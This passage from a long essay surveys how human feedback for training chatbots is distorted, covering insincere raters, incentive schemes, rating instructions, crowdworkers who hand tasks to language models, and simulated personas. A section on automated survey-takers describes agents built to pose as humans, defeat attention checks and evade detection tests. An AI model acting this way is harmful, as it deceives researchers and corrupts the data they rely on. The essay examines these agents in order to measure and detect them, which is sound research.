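where c is larger when both have clear preferences that point the same way. On close calls, this check hardly works. If the rater and the expert would each choose A 60% of the time, c is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a coin flipper agrees 50% of the time. For three of the four public datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 comparisons to tell careful raters from careless ones. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert might have to repeat several hundred of them.

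Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice and paying them for giving the same answer. The chance of a match is (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where η is 1 for a careful rater and 0 for one who flips a coin, and δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.02, a careful rater gives matching answers 99% of the time and a coin flipper 50%, which greatly reduces the number of checks needed.

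They also compare two ways of paying raters. A fixed bonus for reaching a threshold gives someone far above or below it little reason to try harder. Proportional pay rises with the share of matching answers, so every improvement earns something. Both are measured against an ideal in which the company can see how careful each rater is. With n repeated comparisons, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus and like 1/n under proportional pay, which is the fastest rate any scheme can achieve. Quadrupling the repeats would therefore cut the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the fixed bonus. These results apply to raters who dislike uncertain pay. With raters who care only about their average earnings, proportional pay reaches the ideal however few comparisons the company repeats.

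The scheme's weakness is that it pays for consistency regardless of the reason. A rater who always picks the longer reply, or always picks what the client wants, earns the full bonus. In the model with two motives, the rater who ignores the company picks A 73% of the time and the one with m = 2 picks it 27% of the time. If they decide afresh each time, each repeats their own earlier answer on 61% of repeated pairs. Raising m from 2 to 4 increases the second rater's figure to 91%, so the rater who most suppresses their own preference looks the most careful. Liu and colleagues leave such raters out because their model allows only honest or random answers. If honest raters change their scores as often as the PRISM data suggest, the scheme would also underpay some of them.

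Truth serums try to reward honesty more directly. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum of Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, which The Noisy Channel's *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) discusses. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and people earn a second score for predicting accurately. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if few people gave it.

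Honest answers earn more under this rule because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose raters know that either 10% or 40% of them prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, and think the two figures equally likely. A rater who prefers the blunt reply should now think 40% four times as likely as 10%, and so expect about 34% of raters to agree. A rater who prefers the gentle reply should expect only 22% to choose the blunt one. The first rater can foresee that these lower predictions will bring down the average prediction, so the share who choose "blunt" will probably exceed it. On average, that rater scores about 0.17 for answering honestly and −0.12 for lying. A bonus for siding with the majority would pay the same person to lie, because they know they are in the minority either way. The Noisy Channel raises the possibility that most people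 hold an opinion but hide it because each wrongly believes that the others disagree, in which case paying for agreement would encourage them to keep hiding it.

A related scheme, the peer truth serum, pays workers for matching another worker and pays more when the shared answer is uncommon. If 80% of workers usually answer "yes" and 20% answer "no", a match on "no" pays four times as much as a match on "yes". In experiments reported in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, the scheme corrected biases that workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%. Collecting more answers could not have corrected those biases.

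These results are encouraging, but researchers could measure accuracy only because the questions had correct answers. Testing whether truth serums make people more honest about opinions is much harder. Prelec's scheme also assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and who reason as in the example. Few raters would work out the scores for themselves, so most would have to take the company's word that honest answers would earn them more.

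### Instructions about how to choose

An instruction can change how people turn their values into ratings without changing the values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. They taught all participants how the game awards points, then asked them to compare pairs of short drives. A drive can be judged by the total points it earned or by how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. These standards give different verdicts on buying a winning lottery ticket, for example, which is a bad decision with a good result. Most systems that learn from such comparisons are built on the assumption that people add up the points.

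In the first experiment, the researchers displayed either the points or a measure of decision quality beside each drive, without telling people to use it. Each group had about 40 people, and their choices shifted significantly towards whichever standard they saw. In the second, groups of ten learned to calculate and apply one standard, and their choices shifted too. Rewording the question had less effect. Nine people asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" leaned slightly but significantly more towards adding up points than nine asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way.

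In most comparisons, a system trained on the instructed choices more often learned the value of each outcome well enough to drive almost perfectly than one trained on ordinary choices did. The main exception was the group trained to add up points, whose choices led to worse results. So feedback shaped by instructions can convey values more accurately than spontaneous feedback, because it fits the learner's assumptions about how people choose.

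However, the researchers had given everyone the same values at the start, and the instructions covered only how to apply them. A guideline to prefer cautious answers to medical questions, by contrast, changes which values count. Training also has practical limits. People who had learned to add up points in one game still did so when they rated another, but training in the harder standard had no significant effect on choices in the second game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder training wore people out.

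Some raters depart from their own judgment without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes did this to teach it a norm.

### Whose judgment to ask for

Whether raters should give their own opinions depends on why the company is asking. Coyne contrasts three accounts of the rater's role. On the extension account, raters stand in for the designers. On the second, they supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. On the third, they have some authority over how the chatbot should behave, as a representative assembly has authority over laws. Each account implies a different way of recruiting raters and checking their work.

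| Purpose of the rating | Whom to recruit | How to check the ratings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' answers | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether raters agree | Is this dose of medicine correct? |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | Do not expect agreement | Is it offensive to repeat the swear words in a song? |
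| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Do not expect agreement | Should the chatbot take sides in a political controversy? |

OpenAI followed the extension account with InstructGPT. Its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classes the crowdworkers' feedback as evidence, but criticises the researchers for discussing hard cases with them in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' opinions into the feedback.

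A rater who doesn't know which job they are doing has to guess. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could have judged by company policy, public opinion or their own values. In the model with two motives, some contractors would then have a high m and others an m of zero, and the pooled ratings would measure neither the company's values nor the contractors'. Coyne thinks such confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree, and recommends collecting ratings for each quality separately, with matching instructions.

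*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI system should aim to meet the standards suited to its role rather than satisfy raters' preferences. For a general chatbot, those are the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It considers the user's lasting values as well as the immediate request, and may refuse to help hurt other people. It still has to learn what each user likes, but that is a separate task from learning how to help.

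On this view, RLHF already works better than its usual description suggests. A rater who picks the less harmful of two replies is judging how well each meets a standard, much as someone who dislikes curry can still recognise a good one. Personal taste could even mislead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the hypothetical example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that would not settle whether a model should write them.

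This is a serious challenge to the idea that a model should learn the values people express when they use it for their own purposes. But sincerity still matters. A rater can sincerely judge that a reply meets a standard, or can say so because the client seems to want it. In the formula, Δu would become the difference in how well the two replies meet the standard, and m would distort the result as before. The argument also leaves open who sets the standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that society must decide this collectively, and warns against simply pooling ratings by majority. For example, if most raters fail to notice some form of discrimination, it may be better to give more weight to the people it harms.

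### Asking only for personal opinion

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) took the opposite approach from rating by a rubric and asked people to "rely solely on your own opinion" and ignore what the company might value. In the model's terms, they asked for m = 0. The pay suited this request, since the firm that hired the raters set an hourly rate of $28 to $90, depending on country and education. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

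Zhang and colleagues checked that raters were paying attention. In some training tasks, only one of the replies was relevant to the prompt. Raters also had to explain many of their choices, and the researchers removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. These checks were unlikely to favour any opinion, though people who expect to explain themselves may prefer choices that are easy to justify. The researchers did not give a second group a rubric for comparison, so nobody can tell from the dataset how much difference the instruction made.

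Their most important finding is that language models express a narrower range of values than people hold, a problem that honest feedback cannot solve. In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same five countries each saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies. The researchers had selected three of the replies to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual reply. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range of their replies covered only 41% of people's positions.

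A rater can choose only from the replies shown. A grieving rater might want a reply that mentions faith, but if every reply is secular, even a sincere choice will not reveal that preference. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets had no reply that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch because it leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. They may have liked its style more than its values, but many were evidently content with what a standard model offers.

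As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". To test this, they trained models to favour a particular set of values, using prompts from PRISM. When trained on choices between ordinary replies, the models usually expressed those values little better than the originals did. With the more varied replies, they did better in roughly 70–90% of comparisons for most of the training methods. A language model picked the preferred replies in this test, so the results show only what models could learn from a rater's choices, not whether human raters choose sincerely. Zhang and colleagues then used the varied replies for Community Alignment.

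### Values hidden in guidelines

Critics object to rubrics on political grounds because, if designers write the guidelines and raters only apply them, a company can call the result human feedback when the values are its own. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can hide who is responsible for harm, since the company appears to have deferred to independent people. Raters who defer to the guidelines make that appearance more convincing, because their ratings agree and look like a consensus.

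One reply is that personal opinion hides values too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A rater who puts accuracy first might prefer a response that mentions serious illnesses. Another might prefer one that sends the user to a doctor, and a third one that calms them down. The rating records which response the rater preferred but not which principle decided it. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles but work in a system where others can review their decisions. In two widely used sets of safety ratings, they found that raters often used their freedom to choose between principles arbitrarily.

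Written guidelines at least give outsiders something to criticise. Coyne adds that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and that asking raters to extend the designers' judgment keeps the responsibility with the company. This defence is fairly strong on style, but it depends on the company publishing its guidelines and admitting whose values they express, as OpenAI's researchers did when they called the preferences their own. Guidelines also cannot remove the raters' discretion entirely, because no set of rules settles every conflict between accuracy and kindness.

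The defence is weakest on political questions, where reasonable people disagree and a company has no special claim to decide for everyone. On these questions, Coyne would give a representative group of raters real authority. The raters would then need to use their own judgment, because if they tried to guess what the company wanted, the company would in effect still be deciding.

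## Raters who use language models to do the work

A rater can follow the guidelines and get paid without judging anything, by submitting a language model's answer as their own. This is an unusual kind of insincerity, because a rater who submits the answer unread may never have looked at either reply, and so may have no preference to misreport. It is still performed feedback, because the reward for finishing quickly determines which answer the rater submits. The developer also believes it has a person's opinion, whereas a developer who uses simulated raters has openly asked for a model's.

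### How much of the person's judgement survives

In full delegation, the rater pastes the question into a chatbot or has an AI agent complete the whole task in the web browser. The response then reflects nothing of the rater's own view of the item except what they put in the prompt. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, give the example of a shampoo survey, which an agent can answer fluently and at length although it has never used shampoo.

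More of the rater's own judgment survives when they edit a model's draft, since they can delete whatever they disagree with, but how much survives depends on how carefully they read. Most of the crowdworkers in Wu's experiment did not report it when someone reversed their choice, so people may well approve a draft that argues for a view they do not hold. Writing an answer first and having a model polish it is probably safer, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even light editing by a model changed a text's meaning. A developer who sees only the finished text usually cannot tell which of these happened.

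*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how much of their own judgement people keep when they see a model's suggestions before answering. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with five people to each excerpt, and marked which of 20 themes applied. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a line of text, as the same kind of line with AI named as the source, or as options already highlighted on the form. The full text counts 410 crowdworkers, including those in two smaller replications, while the abstract in the conference proceedings counts 350.

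Without GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five crowdworkers chose only 40% of the themes it had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of them, and telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not deter them. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's themes rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what a health department would conclude about why people got vaccinated. The suggestions saved no time, but people felt more confident in their answers.

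Some of this shift may be an improvement. Twenty themes are hard to keep in mind, and a suggestion could remind someone of a theme they would have endorsed anyway. But the two models seem to apply the themes more like each other than like people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other at 0.62, while their matches with unaided crowdworkers were 0.47 and 0.44. Suggestions from either model would therefore push people in a similar direction. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, with no change to the model, when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels that people had made with its help.

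### How common it is

The first estimates are now out of date. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, a task that is tedious for people but easy for ChatGPT. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT. It attributed 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) to a model, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since it judged all five summaries typed without pasting to be human-written. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error on these estimates run from 20% to 61%.

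Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger follow-up in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they estimated that about a third of workers used a model for the same task. They then divided 720 workers among nine conditions. The estimate was 27.6% when nobody discouraged model use. It fell to 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying.

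Estimates like these depend heavily on the detector. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used language models to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 31% of answers in three surveys from 2023 and 2024, and 6% in four surveys from 2021, when almost nobody could have used such a model. The stronger GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrongly flagged more than 40% of the 2021 answers.

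More recent work finds large differences between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted as many times as there were open questions. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a model, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a few operators ran many accounts.

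The newest figures, from October 2026, concern agents that take a whole survey. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests that people rarely fail and agents often do. For instance, they looked for inhuman typing patterns and hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, where respondents were recruited through CloudResearch. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, which was not a statistically significant difference from the Prolific sample. The tests may miss people who only use a model to help with their own answers, so total model use could be far higher than these figures.

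Researchers' experience is similarly mixed. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about AI use between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing model-written answers in their data. The other 56 may have had clean data or may have missed the problem. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

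### Automated survey-takers

A language model agent can pass as a human respondent in a single survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that takes on an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and types letter by letter with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. Westwood showed that such fraud was possible but did not measure how often it happened.

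Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than lasting on a platform that checks identities, devices and behaviour over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, but the distinction is sound. The October 2026 study partly supports it. Its researchers gave commercial agents an improved version of Westwood's instructions, and their tests caught every agent that worked without human help. The tests also caught all six agents that independent experts had designed without seeing the survey.

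One agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise against them, escaped detection every time. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. It would lose money on surveys that pay so little, but some rating work pays much better. Raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset earned $28 to $90 an hour, or about $4 to $12 for 8.2 minutes of work, so an agent like this could already make a profit at the upper end of that range.

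### From written answers to ratings

None of these figures measures how often raters use a model to compare chatbot replies. A model saves a lot of typing on a written answer, but a rater who has chosen between two replies only has to click. A model could also save the rater from reading two long replies, but a careless rater can skip the reading faster by clicking at random.

Some people seem to let a model write for them and then click through the rest of a survey themselves without much care. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of those flagged for using a model passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. All three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. If raters behave the same way, their ratings will contain more random noise and fewer model judgements than the estimates for writing tasks imply.

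Other considerations suggest that raters delegate more. Agents complete entire questionnaires, including the clicks, so the 2026 platform figures probably apply to ratings better than the older ones do. Raters who have to explain their choices, as many did for Community Alignment, also have a writing task, and someone who asks a chatbot for the explanation may as well ask it which reply is better. The published version of the Prolific study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), predicted that model use would spread to multiple-choice tasks because workers are paid to be fast and the tools keep improving. Some raters also use models openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes collecting preference ratings with help from AI, mentions that the guidelines for its human annotators included passages on using language models and web search.

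How often raters use language models to produce preference ratings is unknown, and the rate probably varies as much between employers as between survey platforms. Feedback from ordinary users has an advantage because they earn nothing by clicking a thumbs-up in their own conversations, so they have little reason to delegate the click.

### Uniform answers and a flipped majority

Model-written answers resemble each other. The Prolific summaries that the classifier attributed to a model scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. They were better in one respect, keeping 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, while human summaries kept 31%.

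Uniform answers are a loss when a study is collecting opinions. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other 153 participants did. The others more often chose a friend or relative, or a performer such as Taylor Swift. Thirty percent of the others wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of suspected users. The two groups also differed on six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experience and opinions. But the reported percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 from Prolific, so some of these differences may be due to the platforms' different workers rather than to model use.

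Raters who consult the same model can reverse a majority, as can raters who always pick the longer reply. If 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, but 30% of each side delegate to a model that always picks B, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The majority flips once more than a sixth of raters delegate. If 30% delegate and the model picks A one time in five, A's share is still below half, at 48%. For illustration, the table treats everyone who failed the agent tests as delegating to a model that always picks B.

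| Platform | Failed an agent test | A's share, if 60% really prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 56% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 55% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 54% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 53% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 51% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 48% |
| CloudResearch/Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 35% |

This is close to a worst case. When one reply is plainly better, the model will usually agree with people, so delegation will do little harm. Delegation is most dangerous on questions where models share a leaning that people lack. Nearly all of the 21 models in Meta's comparison, for example, favoured secular values.

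Delegation can also make the data look more reliable than it is, because raters who ask the same model will tend to agree with each other. A bonus for giving the same answer twice would also reward these raters.

### Detection and prevention

Detectors work best on the task they were built for. The classifier from 2023 was 97% accurate on summaries of abstracts it had not seen in training, but GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Speed is an unreliable clue. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 64% of the researchers who had noticed model use cited unusually fast completion as a sign. Yet Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Asking people afterwards helps only a little. In the Prolific study, 11 of the 31 workers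 caught by strict checks admitted using a model.

Even a small error rate matters where cheating is rare. Suppose the agent tests catch every agent online and wrongly flag 2.4% of honest people, the same rate as in person. On Prolific, where 6% failed, about 3.7% of participants would then be agents, and nearly four in ten of the people flagged would be honest. On Mechanical Turk, fewer than one in 25 of those flagged would be honest. A company that refuses to pay anyone who fails would therefore treat many honest Prolific workers unfairly. Of the researchers who had noticed model use, 39% said they had rejected the submissions.

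A click contains no text to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead look at whether raters agree with each other for reasons that a model cannot explain. The developer first has a model rate the same items. It then takes two comparisons on which the model gave the same verdict, say B, and computes

score = agreement with another rater on the same comparison − agreement between the rater's answer on one comparison and the other rater's answer on the second

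A rater who copies the model's answer chooses B both times, so the two terms cancel on average and the score is near zero. Raters who read the replies notice things the model missed and agree more often on the same comparison than across different ones, which gives them a positive score.

The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% under older methods. Some real raters still scored below the average cheater. The method works best when the developer guesses which model the cheaters use, and it can miss someone who forms a view and blends it with the model's. It also gives a low score to sincere raters who always agree with the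 model, or whose tastes nobody else shares, so it is a poor basis for pay when a developer wants unusual opinions.

Trying to prevent model use has side effects too. On Prolific, a gentle request to summarise "in your own words" had no significant effect, while a request not to use AI reduced model use but also produced summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Blocking paste also removes one of the best signs of model use, and it doesn't stop someone from reading a chatbot's verdict in another window and clicking the matching answer. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, suggest supervised video sessions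 with spoken answers as the most reliable check. These are expensive and intrusive, but a developer could use them for a small sample and compare the results with its ordinary ratings.

### When help improves a label

Using a model is not always cheating, and on factual questions it can improve the work. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that experts extracting details of events from text accepted a model's suggestions 60% of the time and finished 25% faster, though the model was far from able to replace them. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2025) found that GPT-4's labels were generally good but very different from human judgement on some tasks, and recommends checking them against labels that people made.

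This defence covers ratings that serve as evidence about facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, because it hardly matters whether the rater knew the right answer or looked it up. It does not cover ratings meant to show what people value, because a model's answer is evidence about the model. Many real comparisons involve both facts and values. A rater who uses a chatbot to check the dose in each reply, and then decides which reply treats a frightened patient better, gives a judgement that is both sincere and better informed. A rater who asks the chatbot which reply is better gives a judgement that is neither, but the recorded choice looks the same. Developers could measure how much the help changes ratings by recording each rater's answer before and after showing a suggestion.

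## Simulated people as a source of feedback

Some developers openly have a language model write requests or rate replies in the role of a described person, such as a retired farmer in Ohio. The feedback is still performed, because the developers tell the model whose opinion to give. Whether it conveys anyone's values depends largely on the source of the description, which may be a demographic label, a model-invented biography, or a real person's past answers.

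### From persona to training data

The developer obtains a persona, has a model write requests or ratings as that person, filters out bad examples and trains on the rest. Persona Hub, an early collection from Tencent AI Lab, contains a billion personas drawn from web data. According to *Polypersona* (2025), Persona Hub's uses include generating maths problems, instructions and game characters. A persona used to generate a maths problem hardly needs to resemble a real person.

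*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) built profiles of simulated people from census survey records of real Americans, using GPT-4 to reject combinations of attributes that made no sense. It added personality traits in realistic proportions, and GPT-4 wrote the rest of each profile. It then reused 3,868 questions that people had asked in PRISM. GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona, and the dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. With 200 pairs for each of 1,586 personas, this gave 317,200 preferences without anyone choosing between two answers. When GPT-4 did choose in character, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

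As a check, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to imitate 20 of the personas. GPT-4's choices mostly agreed well with theirs, at 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the crowdworkers were performing too, so the agreement suggests that people and GPT-4 predict similar preferences for such a character, and those predictions could be wrong.

Newer collections are much larger. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive. Some come from statistical sampling and others from real people's reviews, surveys and self-reports. In 400 controlled trials, its simulated people correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. This measures how well they follow a description rather than how closely they resemble real people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) does not treat a persona's age or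 job as its true preferences but draws them from simulated interactions, where a model still supplies them.

*Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover unusual opinions rather than reproduce average ones. Invented people are well suited to this because a developer can learn that a chatbot handles a hostile user badly without knowing how many users are hostile. The paper recommends that synthetic personas complement human participants instead of replacing them.

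### Labels and invented lives

A demographic label gives a model very little information about the person it is meant to simulate. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. When the question was what life is like in America, the models' answers as white people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision were usually closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

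Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray groups because online text rarely states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. A model asked to rate replies as a blind person may therefore reflect an outsider's impression of blind people. However, when models judged whether a message was toxic, the label changed their answers very little, and the researchers found no such misportrayal. Many preference ratings are more like that task than like writing an essay about one's life.

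The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real members of the groups did. In 100 attempts at a multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically chose only three of the five options. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output made the text incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often reduced the problem but did not remove it.

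Flattening can exaggerate a group's preference in a reward model, whereas random error weakens it. Suppose 60% of a group prefer reply A to reply B. The Bradley–Terry formula then implies a gap of 0.41 between the replies' scores. If the simulated members choose A 90% of the time, the gap becomes 2.20, more than five times as large, and the minority's share of the choices falls from 40% to 10%.

Adding an invented biography looks like a way to restore the variety, but it supplies no new information about the group. If g is the label, b a biography and y an answer, then by the rules of probability

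Σ P(y | b, g) P(b | g) = P(y | g)

where the sum runs over all possible biographies. Suppose a model believes that half of a state's retired teachers vote Democratic. It gives half of them a love of gardening, which it associates with a 70% chance of voting Democratic, and half a love of hunting, which it associates with 30%. The average is still 50%. If it makes 80% of them gardeners, the average rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, although the model has learned nothing about teachers.

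Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six models to generate about a million personas, in four versions ranging from bare census attributes to free-form life stories. The more a model wrote, the further the simulated votes in American presidential elections moved from the real ones. With the fullest biographies from one Llama model, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. Personas with more invented detail also tended to prefer environmentally friendly cars and liberal arts degrees, and to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The biographies became more positive in tone as they got longer, which fits the idea that models write an unrepresentative sample of lives.

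Adding detail to the profiles of simulated people sometimes makes their answers more realistic. *DeepPersona* (2025) reports that simulated citizens with its richer profiles gave answers to a personality test that were 17% closer to real national data than those of other simulated citizens. A better method of inventing people can therefore correct some of the bias, but a developer still cannot use it to learn what any particular person thinks.

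### Records of one person

A developer can instead give the model a real person's past answers and ask how that person would answer a new question. Researchers call this simulated person a digital twin. Early results were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews predicted people's answers to a large American social survey 83% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Twins built only from demographic facts reached 74%.

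Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions, ran 19 new studies with them on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, and asked each person's digital twin the same questions.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
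| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. Adding the earlier answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, which reflects whether the twins rank people correctly. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both give 3, and full twins might give 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

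A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and the researchers' best setting reached only 0.23, even though they also tested newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The twins' answers were closer to what the same model answered without personal information than to what the people they represented answered. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of 164 outcomes, so flattening also occurs in models newer than the 2023 ones that Wang and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues suggest that the earlier interview study may have benefited from using well-known survey questions that were in the model's training data.

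The twins' weaknesses are a problem for learning values. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable, and the twins tended to choose that answer. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A good average score can hide such misrepresentation of particular groups, which Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, treat as a separate risk from general inaccuracy.

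Simulating more people would not remove errors that the twins share. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a more cautious use, in which a crowdworker's twin answers only when it is confident and leaves the rest to the crowdworker. The twin answered about half the questions and was off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

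### Simulated users

Developers also simulate the user's side of a conversation, usually by telling an assistant model to act as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained what they call a user language model on real users' turns. They took 343,951 WildChat conversations, had GPT-4o summarise what each user was trying to do, and trained a small Llama model to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned when users end a conversation.

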